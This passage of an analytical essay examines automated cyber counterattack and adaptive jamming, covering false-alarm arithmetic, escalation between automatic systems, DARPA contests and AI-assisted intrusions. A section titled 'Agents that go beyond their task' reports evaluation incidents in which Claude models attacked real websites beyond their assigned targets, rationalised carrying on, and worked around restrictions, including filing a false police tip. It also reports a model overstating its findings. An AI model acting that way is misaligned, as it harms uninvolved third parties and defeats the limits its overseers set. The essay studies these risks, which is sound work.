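Now suppose that the system counterattacks the apparent source of every alarm, and that 60% of real attacks arrive through relays, which are innocent parties' computers. Of the 99 real attacks it detects, about 59 come through relays and 40 come directly from the attacker's own machine. Of the system's 1,099 counterattacks, then, about 3.6% hit the attacker, 5% hit relays, and 91% hit someone who had nothing to do with an attack.

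The example may understate the share of attacks that pass through relays. Blaze told Zetter that "pretty much all attacks" pass through the systems of innocent users. If the true share were 95%, only about five of the 1,099 counterattacks would reach an attacker's own machine. Blaze also said that anyone building such a system would take relays into account, so MonsterMind might not have struck back at every visible source. Some defenders would also count a hit on a relay as a success, because it can stop the attack for a while. Even if those hits count as successes, nine out of ten counterattacks in the example achieve nothing.

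Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detection system, and the rate it needs may be unattainably low. A lecture example in the University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection* gives a similar result with less extreme numbers. If 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector is 90% accurate, about 92% of alarms are false. The NSA had trouble with false alarms too. The patterns it was testing on decrypted traffic still needed work to separate true hits from false ones, according to an early 2012 status report in its *Net Defense from Encrypted Communications*.

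### What would have to improve

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would leave the share of counterattacks that reach an attacker's own machine at about 3.6%, but cutting the false alarm rate would raise it. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, about half of all alarms would be real and 20% of counterattacks would reach the attacker's machine. Even with no false alarms, the share would be only 40%, because the other 60% of attacks come through relays.

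For nine in ten counterattacks to reach an attacker's machine, the false alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to one in a million, and the share of attacks coming through relays would have to fall to about 9% or less. The defender can try to reduce false alarms, but the attackers decide how often to use relays.

The defender can also monitor traffic in which attacks are more common. If 10,000 of the million events were real attacks, about 91% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. The Pentagon had that advantage against FloodNet in 1998, but a system that monitors all traffic entering a country year-round does not have it.

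The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold so that the system acts only on stronger evidence, but it then misses more real attacks. The table shows this trade-off for the same million events, with assumed detection rates for the two higher thresholds.

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Attacks detected | Attacks missed | Total alarms | Alarms that are real | Counterattacks that reach the attacker's machine |
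|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | 99 | 1 | 1,099 | 9% | 3.6% |
| Higher | 0.01% | 80 | 20 | 180 | 44% | 18% |
| Highest | 0.001% | 50 | 50 | 60 | 83% | 33% |

At the highest threshold, the system misses half of all attacks, and two thirds of its counterattacks still go to the wrong machine. However, a defender could block at the original threshold, since a mistaken block is easy to undo, and counterattack only at the highest. Most of the attacks in the "missed" column would then be blocked, although the system wouldn't counterattack their sources. This weakens the case for automatic counterattack, because blocking would already provide most of the protection.

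The system could also wait before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes policies that include a waiting time. A second detector could use the delay to check the first. If each had a false alarm rate of 0.1% and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about only one harmless event in a million. In practice, the same odd but harmless traffic would often trigger both. A second detector also wouldn't help with relays, because it would correctly confirm that the attack was coming from the clinic's server. Waiting also loses some of the speed that was the reason for automating the system.

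Hitting the right machine doesn't guarantee the right effect either. Zetter cites Microsoft's attempt to take down two botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which also disabled thousands of unrelated internet domains. Snowden told Bamford about a worse accident in 2012, which he had heard about from an intelligence officer. According to the officer, NSA hackers tried to install spying software on a central router at a large Syrian internet provider but broke the router, and Syria lost its connection to the internet. The story is second-hand, and some readers of Schneier's blog doubted that one router could have done this. But in both cases people had picked the target and had time to study it, and an automatic system would not have that time.

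### Provoking a counterattack on purpose

The arithmetic so far covers only accidental errors, but an opponent can also cause errors deliberately. Snowden gave Bamford the example of someone in China making an attack appear to come from Russia. "And then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital," he said.

Such a provocation disables the hospital's computers and leaves the United States to take the blame for an attack it did carry out. The provocateur needs only to send traffic that the American system will recognise as an attack and trace to the hospital's address, and doesn't need a weapon capable of damaging the hospital. The original attack doesn't have to succeed, and the provocateur may prefer it to be obvious.

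A high detection rate makes the detector easier to deceive. In the example above, a detector that catches 99% of attacks would also raise an alarm for 99% of convincing imitations. Raising the threshold would filter out innocent accidents but not a deliberate fake, because an opponent can make the fake blatant enough to exceed the threshold.

TUTELAGE's automatic block shows why the type of response matters. It reacted to fixed phrases in the traffic, which are easy to copy, so someone who falsified the source address might have tricked it into blocking a bystander. The bystander would have been unable to reach Pentagon websites until somebody removed the block, but would have lost a computer if the same rule had triggered a destructive response.

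Keeping the counterattack rule secret offers some protection, since an opponent who doesn't know the rule can't be sure of triggering it. But the visible effects of each counterattack would reveal something about the rule. A list of places never to attack, such as hospitals, would help only while its addresses were correct and complete. A better safeguard is to require evidence that doesn't depend on the visible source, such as intelligence from inside the attacker's own network, but that evidence is often missing. Angwin and colleagues report that the NSA had to link hackers to a specific foreign power before searching for their traffic, and that the agency complained this requirement left a "huge collection gap" because it was often hard to know who was behind an intrusion. Software acting within seconds is unlikely to have identified attackers more reliably.

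### Two automatic systems

If an automatic counterattack hits a computer on a network that has its own automatic counterattack system, that system may treat it as a new attack and respond. Wilson and Donnelly, in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, use the term "flash wars" for conflicts too fast for people to oversee.

In a simple model of when such an exchange dies out, each counterattack triggers, on average, r further counterattacks. The first leads to r more, those lead to r² more, and so on, so the expected total is 1 + r + r² + r³ + …. If r is less than 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − r), which is 2 at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

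The total climbs steeply as r approaches 1. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20, and at 0.99 it reaches 100. A small change in either side's software could therefore turn a brief exchange into a very long one. False alarms make this worse by starting more chains. The 1,099 counterattacks in the earlier example would grow to about 2,200 at r = 0.5 and about 11,000 at r = 0.9.

The value of r depends on how often a counterattack lands on a network that has an automatic system, how often that system notices, and how many counterattacks it launches in reply. If one network in ten has such a system, and each system launches one counterattack for every attack it notices, r can't exceed 0.1 and chains are short. If half of all networks have one and each launches two, r can reach 1. So a country that tests its system while few others have one may find it stable, and the danger may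 appear only as others adopt similar systems.

An exchange of automatic counterattacks can end even if one side is aggressive, as long as the other is cautious enough. Suppose system A launches 0.5 counterattacks on average for each one it receives, and system B launches 1.5. Each full round multiplies the number of counterattacks by 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.75, so the exchange eventually dies out. If A never responds to counterattacks, the exchange ends after B's first reply. A strict daily cap on counterattacks would be one form of the algorithmic circuit breakers that Wilson and Donnelly recommend. A cap on one side is enough to end a two-sided exchange, but not one that has spread to bystanders with their own automatic systems.

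The model counts counterattacks but not the damage they do, even though ten crashed desktop computers matter less than one crashed power station. It also keeps r constant, but in reality r might fall as networks go offline or people unplug machines, or rise if the systems are programmed to respond more harshly to repeated attacks.

### Has cyber conflict escalated?

Experience so far gives some reason to doubt Snowden's fear that MonsterMind could accidentally start a war. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews 48 propositions about cyber conflict collected by Healey, Jervis and Nandrajog. One is that cyber conflict escalates within cyberspace but has not yet escalated out of it. Lohn also notes a common argument that the effects of cyberattacks have historically been small and reversible, and cites Healey and Jervis's suggestion that hacking can work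 as a "pressure release valve", letting a government hit back at a rival with a cyber operation instead of something more dangerous.

This is less reassuring about MonsterMind than about war. According to the proposition, conflict does escalate within cyberspace, where automatic systems would fight each other, both by spreading to new targets and by becoming more severe. The proposition also describes only what has happened so far, not how likely escalation is. Another proposition on the same list is that cyber conflict may invite escalation, miscalculation and instability, and Lohn describes the review's own assessments as preliminary.

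The record also mostly covers decisions made by people, and some of their reasons for restraint would not apply to a machine. The list also says that cyber conflict moves at network speed tactically but more slowly at the strategic level. Officials usually have days or weeks to find out what happened and decide whether to respond. An automatic counterattack moves the decision to retaliate from the strategic level to the faster tactical one.

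People can also decide not to retaliate. If Snowden's story about the Syrian router is true, the United States cut off a country's internet in the middle of a civil war, and no retaliation followed. According to Bamford, the Syrians were apparently more interested in restoring the connection than in finding out who had broken it. The NSA's hackers joked that they could blame Israel if they were caught. A Syrian system programmed to strike the apparent source of an attack might have retaliated, possibly against the wrong country.

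Small, reversible effects could still favor restraint when machines make the decisions. If both systems can only cut connections for an hour, even a long exchange may do little lasting harm. Automation might even remove some human causes of escalation, such as anger and the fear of looking weak, and a cap on counterattacks would hold even when a frightened official wanted to ignore it.

There is no known exchange between two national systems of this kind, so it isn't possible to tell from history which of these effects is stronger. A government could measure r directly by running two copies of its own system against each other on a closed network. But in a real conflict r would also depend on the opponent's rules, which the opponent would presumably keep secret.

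## Autonomous hacking machines and the argument from speed

Two years after Snowden described MonsterMind, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a public hacking contest between machines called the Cyber Grand Challenge. On 4 August 2016, in Las Vegas, seven computer systems spent the day breaking into each other's programs and repairing their own, while the people who had built them could not intervene.

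### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA had picked the seven finalists in a 2015 qualifying round. In the final, each system guarded its own server, and all the servers ran the same programs. The organisers had written these programs for the contest and put flaws in them, and the programs were new to all the systems. A system could look for flaws, replace its own copy of a program with a repaired one, or write an exploit to use against a rival's copy. An exploit is an input that uses a flaw to take control of a program or read its secrets.

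In every round, a team's score for each program was availability × security × evaluation. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked properly and quickly. Security was 2 if no rival had exploited the team's copy and 1 if any had. Evaluation was 1 + k/6, where k was how many of the six rivals the team had exploited.

A system whose program ran perfectly, resisted every attack and attacked nobody scored 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. Exploiting three rivals as well raised the score to 3, and exploiting all six raised it to 4. Being exploited halved the score, so attack and defence counted equally.

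Installing a repaired version of a program took it offline for a round, and a poor repair could slow it down afterwards. A system could therefore lose more points by fixing a flaw than by leaving it alone, at least if no rival found the flaw.

Mayhem, built by the Carnegie Mellon University spinoff ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize even though it malfunctioned for part of the final. It then competed against 14 human teams in the hacking tournament at DEF CON, a convention held the same week. It finished last, although it was ahead of some teams at times. The result was a fair measure of the gap between the best machine and the best people in 2016, but it is little guide to the systems of 2026.

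The contest did not test target selection, so a system could win without being able to tell an attacker's computer from a clinic's hijacked server. Each system had six opponents on a closed network, with no other machines to hit. It could choose which of the six to attack, but all six had entered the contest and expected to be attacked. The systems gave each exploit and the name of a rival to the referee's software, which ran the attack for them, so an attacker could not hide behind a relay or falsify an address. The score also took no account of who had attacked first, so an exploit wasn't a response to anything.

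### A second contest, without the attacks

DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, dropped the attacks on rivals. Its systems earned points for finding flaws in widely used open-source software and for repairing them. To prove that a flaw was real, they had to produce an input that triggered it in a test copy of the software.

In the final, which ended in August 2025, the seven systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. By DARPA's revised count, they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws already in the code and repaired 11. The average task took about 45 minutes and cost about $152. Team Atlanta, a group led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, won the $4 million first prize.

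Finding and repairing flaws has since become a selling point of commercial models. In *Cyber Offense*, the lawyers Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) expect models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can do both by itself, to become the minimum standard for secure software development. A repair closes the opening to every attacker, so it needs no attribution. But a repair written in 45 minutes may take longer to install. The US Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch when Welchia arrived in August 2003, and an organisation with old or critical equipment may have equally good reasons to wait.

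### How fast attacks run now

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude models to spy on organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work and, at its peak, performed several operations a second.

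People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, testing it and getting in, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours working through a victim's database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to steal. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a major discovery.

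In a July 2026 campaign against Taiwan, attackers ran up to eight AI agents in parallel. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* describes an archive of 1,395 files that the Israeli security company Dream recovered from the campaign. In four days, the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers then turned to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. When one approach failed, the software assigned another agent to find an alternative.

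Dream called this attack autonomous from end to end. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs described a mixture of manual work and AI assistance. Kevin Surace, a security executive quoted in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, called it "near-autonomous" because people had chosen the targets and set the objectives. The pace, which was the same whoever was directing the agents, matters more to the defender than this disagreement. Another group, which Trend Micro tracks, used an AI agent to help compromise six government bodies in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026.

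Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley commands the 16th Air Force, the US Air Force's cyber force. In a speech on 26 August 2026, Hensley said that AI agents now took "minutes and seconds" to do reconnaissance and write exploits, which had once taken months or years. "We must field defenses that move just as fast," Hensley added. Guzman reported the speech in *16th Air Force Advances Cyber Defenses*.

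Hensley was talking about single steps, whereas whole intrusions in the public record took hours or days. That record probably lags behind what attackers can do, because it consists of operations that somebody caught and the models available in late 2026 are better than the ones behind the 2025 campaign. Still, a defender who plans for an intrusion that lasts an hour has more choices than one who assumes it will end in seconds.

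### The case for answering at machine speed

Supporters of automatic counterattack can build a strong case from this evidence. Approval takes time even when everyone agrees, as when the NSA took nearly three hours to block two domains. In the campaign Anthropic described, Claude could go from its first scan to a foothold inside the victim's network faster than that. Approving an attack on a foreign server would probably take longer than blocking a domain, and by then the files would already have been stolen.

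The number of attacks makes the problem worse. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million attacks a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025, according to Blanchard and Satter. That is about 30 a second. If an analyst spent one minute on each, reviewing a single day's attacks would take nearly 5,500 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. No government will hire that many analysts, so most of these attacks will get either an automatic response or no response.

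Blocking also leaves the attacker free to try again. A human intruder who fails repeatedly may get tired or move on, but the agents in the Taiwanese case kept ranking new routes and trying them. The defender has to stop every attempt because the attacker needs only one to succeed. Disabling the machine that runs the agents would end all the attempts at once.

In a flood attack, stopping the source may look like the only remedy. Suppose a ministry's connection can carry 10 gigabits a second, its legitimate visitors use 2, and an attacker sends another 98. The total is 100, so only about a tenth of the visitors' traffic gets through. Even a perfect filter on the ministry's own equipment would not help, because the connection fills up before the traffic reaches the filter.

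Some officers also want attackers to suffer consequences. Hensley's plan for defending Air Force networks includes "proactive cost imposition", which the Air Force's account defines as rapidly detecting, disrupting and mitigating hostile activity. Breaking Defense's *With AI hackers in mind, Air Forces Cyber develops defensive 'campaign plan'* reports that Hensley went further in the speech, listing ways to confuse attackers and waste their time and then asking, "What is it that we can do to attack them for attacking us?" Neither account says that software would launch such an attack without approval. But if attacks cost almost nothing to repeat, a defender who only blocks them gives the attacker no reason to stop.

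### Which steps have to be fast

The time between an intrusion and an effective response is spent noticing the intrusion, deciding what to do, and doing it. Delegating the decision to software shortens only the second step, and in the known cases the first took much longer. The agents that Dream studied ran for four days in early July. Taiwan's cyber security institute began issuing warnings on 20 July, roughly two weeks later. Some officials may have known earlier, but if those dates reflect when the defenders noticed, a ten-minute approval would have added almost nothing to the delay, and better detection would have shortened it.

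The attackers' practice also weakens the claim that there is no time for a person to decide. The operators in Anthropic's case kept a human decision before each serious step, which added only minutes to an operation that ran for hours. The comparison isn't perfect, since attackers choose when to start and can pause, while a defender loses files during every minute of review. But a defender can cut the intruder off first and then take the ten minutes for review.

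Cutting off an intruder does require machine speed. Software can disconnect an infected computer, lock a stolen account, cancel its passwords or block traffic from an address within seconds, without affecting anyone else's equipment. These steps would have addressed the main harms in Taiwan, because an intruder using 85 government accounts loses access when the government locks them, wherever the intruder's own machine is. Surace pointed out that the attack exploited familiar failures in managing identities, which a defender can fix in advance, when speed is not needed. Even Matt Hartman, a security executive who told SC Media that defenders must "fight automation with automation", asked for automatic responses that contain attacks.

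The volume of attacks is a good reason to automate blocking but a poor reason to automate counterattacks. If automatic filters dealt with 99.9% of Taiwan's 2.63 million daily attacks, 2,630 would remain, and five or six analysts could look at them all at a minute each. Serious cases take far longer than a minute, but there are fewer of them. The total probably also includes a great many routine probes that never had a chance of succeeding. High volume also multiplies the mistakes of an automated counterattack system. If it struck back at only one in a thousand of these attacks, it would launch 2,630 counterattacks a day, each exposed to the attribution errors that made MonsterMind so risky.

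The flood is a harder case, but counterattack doesn't solve it well. Fitting the ministry's traffic back into its connection requires cutting the flood from 98 gigabits to 8, or by about 92%. If the flood comes from 10,000 hijacked devices sending equal amounts, a counterattack would have to disable about 9,200 of them, and their owners are victims too. If the source addresses are false, the counterattack would disable machines that had sent nothing. The ministry's internet provider has far more capacity and can discard the flood before it reaches the ministry. If the provider removed 99% of it, less than 1 gigabit would remain, and every visitor would get through.

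One server may be directing all 10,000 devices, and disabling it might end the flood. But the traffic comes from the devices, so finding the server takes an investigation. By the time that is done, the response no longer has to happen in seconds.

Of the reasons to counterattack, deterrence depends least on speed. A hacking group loses as much if its servers are taken down on Thursday instead of Monday, and the delay gives the defender time to check whose servers they are. Only the people running the agents can be deterred in the ordinary sense, and they need to understand why they were hit. They may also lose little, because the attackers in the Taiwanese case built their system from free software that they could install again elsewhere.

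### Limits of containment

Automatic isolation also needs limits, because it can take a hospital's records offline, and an attacker who knows what triggers it can set it off on purpose.

Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion article that argues for defence at machine speed, proposes several conditions. Software should have information about what a machine does and what depends on it before acting. Its powers should start narrow and grow as people gain confidence in it, and people should understand why it acted and be able to reverse its actions quickly. The article warns that without a clear view of the network, automated defence becomes "automated guesswork". It is equally critical of approval by an analyst who has no context. A wider network of automatic counterattacks would fail to meet several of these conditions, because a defender rarely knows what else a foreign server does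 and cannot restart it after a mistake.

The edge of a network isn't always easy for software to detect. Raghavan and colleagues describe an AI agent that patrols an organisation's systems with permission to take certain defensive steps. An intruder has taken over a switch, which the agent examines like any other system. The legal risk is low while the agent stays inside the organisation's network. If it follows the intruder to a third party's computer and applies the same steps there, it has left the network without anyone deciding that it should. Cloud services make this worse because a step aimed at one virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, can affect other customers on the same physical equipment.

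Some of what Hensley wants is possible without leaving the defender's network. Decoy systems can waste an intruder's time, and a defender can redirect traffic from infected machines to a server it controls. Decoys might work especially well against AI agents. Claude overstated its findings in the 2025 campaign even though nobody was trying to mislead it, and operators have to spend time checking every false success. But nobody has published a good measurement of this effect, and newer models may be harder to fool.

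Defenders who want the option of counterattack can make a serious argument that containment isn't always enough. Some systems can't be disconnected. Hensley's list of networks to defend first includes nuclear command and control, global logistics and critical infrastructure. If an attacker wants to stop a power company from controlling its grid, disconnecting the controls has the same effect. Providers can also run out of capacity in a very large flood of traffic, or may be in a country that doesn't cooperate. Containment does nothing about data that has already left the network, and it protects only the organisation that uses it. The attackers in Taiwan moved on from government systems to energy companies, and disabling their server after the first intrusion might have protected the later targets.

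Courts and service providers can deal with part of this problem. Anthropic ended the hackers' access to Claude by banning their accounts as it identified them over ten days. In 2020, Microsoft got an emergency court order and disabled the internet addresses of the servers controlling Trickbot, a criminal network of infected machines. Raghavan and colleagues also describe a case from 2026 in which Google took down dozens of domains belonging to IPIDEA, one of the largest networks that route traffic through home internet connections. Google made the relays harder to use without attacking the computers of the people whose connections were involved.

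These measures take days or longer, and they can provoke a reaction. When the FBI and its partners disrupted an operation by the Chinese hacking group Flax Typhoon, hackers in China flooded them with traffic and stopped only when they realised they were attacking the FBI. A machine programmed to resist interference might have continued the attack.

The speed argument still has force in a narrow set of cases, where an attack is doing serious damage, the victim can't disconnect, no provider can help in time, and disabling an identified machine would stop the attack. Even then, a commander could study a known hostile server beforehand and approve it as a target, leaving only the engagement to software. If the server is new, software can assemble the evidence so that the commander can decide faster. The US Army seems to be taking this approach. DVIDS's *Speed as a Weapon*, an article on the Army's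 cyber defence, describes a commander who needs an immediate picture of the intrusion, its effects and "the counter-attack options". Fully automatic target selection would help only when the server is unfamiliar and even a few minutes' delay would be too long, which is also when the evidence about the server is weakest.

### Agents that go beyond their task

All of this assumes that software stays within the limits people set. In 2026, Anthropic published evidence that capable agents sometimes exceed those limits. None of the incidents it described was a counterattack, but several involved a target that nobody had meant to affect.

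The closest parallel to the Cyber Grand Challenge is a set of hacking tests in which Claude had to break into fictional targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it access. One fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and attacked it, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the system as real in every run, but it never stopped for that reason. Another model could not reach its assigned target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

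Here too, the agents were assigned targets in the game but found different ones. Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It later also pointed to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. When Anthropic recreated the scenarios, two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 31% to 33% of runs, down from 82%. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the wider review found a fourth incident and that the models had run without the cyber safeguards included in Anthropic's released products.

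In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed milder incidents on real websites, some run by US government agencies. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic classed most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. An unreleased model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to invent and perform examples on random web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms.

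Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic judged these cases to have had "minimal real-world impact". The police site had marked the tip as spam. The same persistence could be more serious in a defensive agent. If an agent assigned to stop an attack can't reach the approved server, it might turn to another machine that looks connected to the attack. A list of forbidden actions would help only if it included that one.

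Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so that a model's judgement about what is real matters less. A defence that only blocks and isolates can work under a similar restriction, with no technical means of acting on outside systems, but a system built to counterattack needs that access.

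## Jammers that choose which signals to attack

Software that defends a computer network can do most of its work without touching anyone else's equipment, but a jammer transmits into airspace that other people's receivers share. Even so, armed forces have long let aircraft jammers respond to hostile radars automatically, using rules that people wrote before take-off. Engineers are now building jammers that generate their own responses to signals nobody has recorded before.

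### The stored response

When a fighter flies within range of an air-defence radar, a receiver on the aircraft picks up the radar's pulses and measures their frequency, length and spacing. Software compares these measurements with the threat library, a stored list of known signals with a programmed response for each. If they match a radar that guides missiles, the jammer transmits the response listed for it. When several radars match at once, the software also has to rank them, because the jammer has limited power. Janes describes the same sequence in EPAWSS, a self-protection system for the US F-15 fighter. The system samples the radio spectrum, identifies threats, ranks them and divides its jamming among them.

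Analysts decide, perhaps years ahead, that every radar of a certain type is a threat, and they choose how the jammer will respond to it. Under the Pentagon's standard for weapons, a radar type is only a general class of target, so the software selects the individual target. But the analysts can read and test every entry in the jammer's library, and the same signal should get the same response on every flight.

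The method fails when a radar transmits something that isn't in the library. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop advanced electronic warfare (EW)* (2016) explains that jammers are good at recognising radars that keep to fixed frequencies, but modern radars can change their signals through software. Trevithick's *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (2026) describes a case from US patrols along NATO's eastern border after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded the F-35 wing involved, said that intelligence had located a Russian SA-20 missile system. The F-35 detected its signal but did not identify it, possibly because the Russians were using a mode they normally reserve for war.

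A library can also produce a wrong match. *AI for Electromagnetic Warfare*, a 2026 paper from the French defence company Thales (Courtat, Deveraux and colleagues), warns that a system may misclassify a new or altered signal and respond inappropriately.

To add an entry, the US Air Force gathers recordings of new signals from around the world and sends them to analysts in Florida, who return updated files to the aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) reports that this can take months for older aircraft, though the analysts can do it in hours for a growing number of systems. Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) concluded in the RAND report *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* that aircraft must adapt within seconds or minutes to deal with the most advanced threats.

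### Learning a response during the mission

Cognitive electronic warfare is an attempt to close this gap with software that chooses its responses and learns from their results during the mission. In JED's *How AI is Rewriting the Rules of EW*, Haigh contrasts it with the AI that scans airport luggage, which applies a fixed model.

Suppose the fighter's receiver picks up a pattern that matches nothing in the library. The software compares it with known signals and estimates that it comes from a radar tracking the aircraft. It tries a response that works on similar radars and monitors what the radar does next. If the radar goes back to searching the sky, the response probably worked. If it keeps tracking, the software tries another response.

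A simple system can learn from the outcome by keeping a score for each response that estimates how likely it is to work. After each attempt, the new score = old score + a × (result − old score), where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a sets how fast the system learns. Suppose two responses both start at 0.5 and a is 0.4. If the first fails, its score falls to 0.3. If the second then works, its score rises to 0.7, and the system will choose it over the first the next time it detects that signal. Practical systems are more elaborate, but Haigh describes the same principle, in which the system updates its expectations from experience and picks the action with the best expected reward.

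Haigh wants systems that can learn from a single observation, because a rare radar mode may be lethal before anyone has observed it several times. But one misleading result can then greatly distort the system's estimate. If a, the weight on the newest result, is 0.9, a single false success would raise a useless response's score from 0.5 to 0.95.

The jammer is likely to misjudge its results because it can't see the radar operator's screen. A radar that stops tracking may have lost the aircraft, but its crew may also have switched it off or handed the job to another radar. Results against radio links are even harder to judge, because jamming affects the receiver and the jammer hears only the transmitter. If the transmitter repeats a message or changes channel, the first message probably didn't get through. An opponent who understood this could fake the expected reaction and teach the jammer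 to rely on jamming that doesn't work. Haigh told JED that no system is foolproof against an adversary and that training on varied data is the best protection.

### What DARPA tested

DARPA started the Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) programme in 2010. According to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025), it dealt with communications, such as battlefield radios and the mobile phones that can set off roadside bombs. Specialists had been developing new jamming responses in laboratories, largely by hand. DARPA's official summary, *BLADE*, describes moving this work into the field, where software would detect a new radio threat, devise a response and judge its effect from changes in the threat's transmissions.

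RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016) gives the contractor's account of a flight test. Engineers flew for several hours in a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft, at a government test site. The test signals came from military radios, mobile phones and specialised data links. The software detected, analysed and jammed links that were adapting to interference while more than 25 government representatives watched, at a speed Lockheed Martin described as "minutes, not months".

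The test showed that the whole loop could work in flight against real transmissions. But the testers had supplied the signals, so every matching signal was a legitimate target. In a town near a front line, a matching signal could come from a civilian's phone, because many of the thousands of phones there may be the same model as the one wired to a bomb.

The second programme, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), began in 2012 and applied the idea to radars. DARPA tasked it with isolating an unknown radar among hostile, friendly and neutral signals, deducing the threat it posed, creating and transmitting a jamming response, and assessing the effect from the radar's behaviour. Military and Aerospace Electronics lists separating hostile signals from friendly and neutral ones among the main challenges. The design allowed the system to operate autonomously or with a person in the loop.

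BAE Systems, one of the contractors, tested its software thousands of times against radar simulators. Its *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) reports that the software could characterise advanced threats and adapt its jamming to them in a closed-loop test, in which the jammer and the simulated radar react to each other. The company planned to test it next against the most advanced radars in the US inventory. *Defense Innovation and Research* (Walker, 2017), written testimony to a Senate subcommittee by DARPA's acting director, describes tests on the Navy's F/A-18 and work towards including ARC in upgrades to the F-35 and the Navy's Next Generation Jammer.

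These accounts support the claim that a machine can find an effective response to an unfamiliar signal. But none of them gives an error rate or mentions whether the software ever jammed a signal it should have left alone, and there is little public evidence on how reliably it picks the right signal.

### What is in service

Progress from these tests to everyday use has been slow. In December 2025, Military and Aerospace Electronics reported that some cognitive tools had reached testing and evaluation, but that full operational use had not yet begun.

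The AI that has reached American squadrons mainly identifies signals. Raytheon's CADS adds AI to a radar warning receiver, which alerts pilots to hostile radars. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in February 2025 that CADS had completed its flight tests. More than 600 compatible receivers were already flying on older aircraft (Breaking Defense, 2025), so the upgrade could spread quickly. Deepwave (2026), which makes part of the system, announced in March 2026 that the Air National Guard was using it on F-16s to identify and prioritise threats.

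Lockheed Martin tested a similar aid on the F-35, where an AI model identified ambiguous signals and showed the results on the pilot's display. Engineers on the ground then taught the model a new type of emitter within minutes rather than months and reloaded it for the next flight, though people still labelled the new signals between flights. Trevithick notes that the F-35 still relies on a threat library, and calls a system that can update itself mid-mission a "holy grail" of the field.

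Drones are getting more freedom. In March 2026, the defence companies L3Harris and Shield AI ran a simulated mission in which several drones pooled what they detected and one used the shared data to plan its movements. Taylor (2026), in *Electronic warfare autonomy software demonstrated by L3Harris, Shield AI*, adds that a drone called Green Wolf supplied the electronic attack. Singsit (2026), in *L3Harris and Shield AI complete first autonomous DiSCO EW drone flight*, reported the first live trial in July. According to Łysoń (2026), in *Wyjątkowe możliwości prowadzenia wojny. Drony zrobiły coś, czego nikt się nie spodziewał*, drones in that trial analysed unknown transmissions and the software rerouted the drones that followed. Choosing a path around a signal is less contentious than choosing a signal to jam.

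Constant drone attacks have pushed Ukraine to automate more of the step from detection to jamming. In 2022, separate teams along the front called out targets and jammed them, according to StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Electronic Intelligence Innovation* (2026). Newer Ukrainian systems combine detection, identification and suppression. One of them, Kvertus's Atlas, looks for the radio links that carry a drone's controls and video and then jams them, according to Armada International's *No Pasarán*. NextGenDefense reports that Atlas can connect thousands of detectors and jammers, and that its algorithms make some decisions on their own. Kvertus says several brigades already use it, Rozouvan reports in *Ukraine's Kvertus develops defence system for 'neutralising' UAVs at 1,800 m*.

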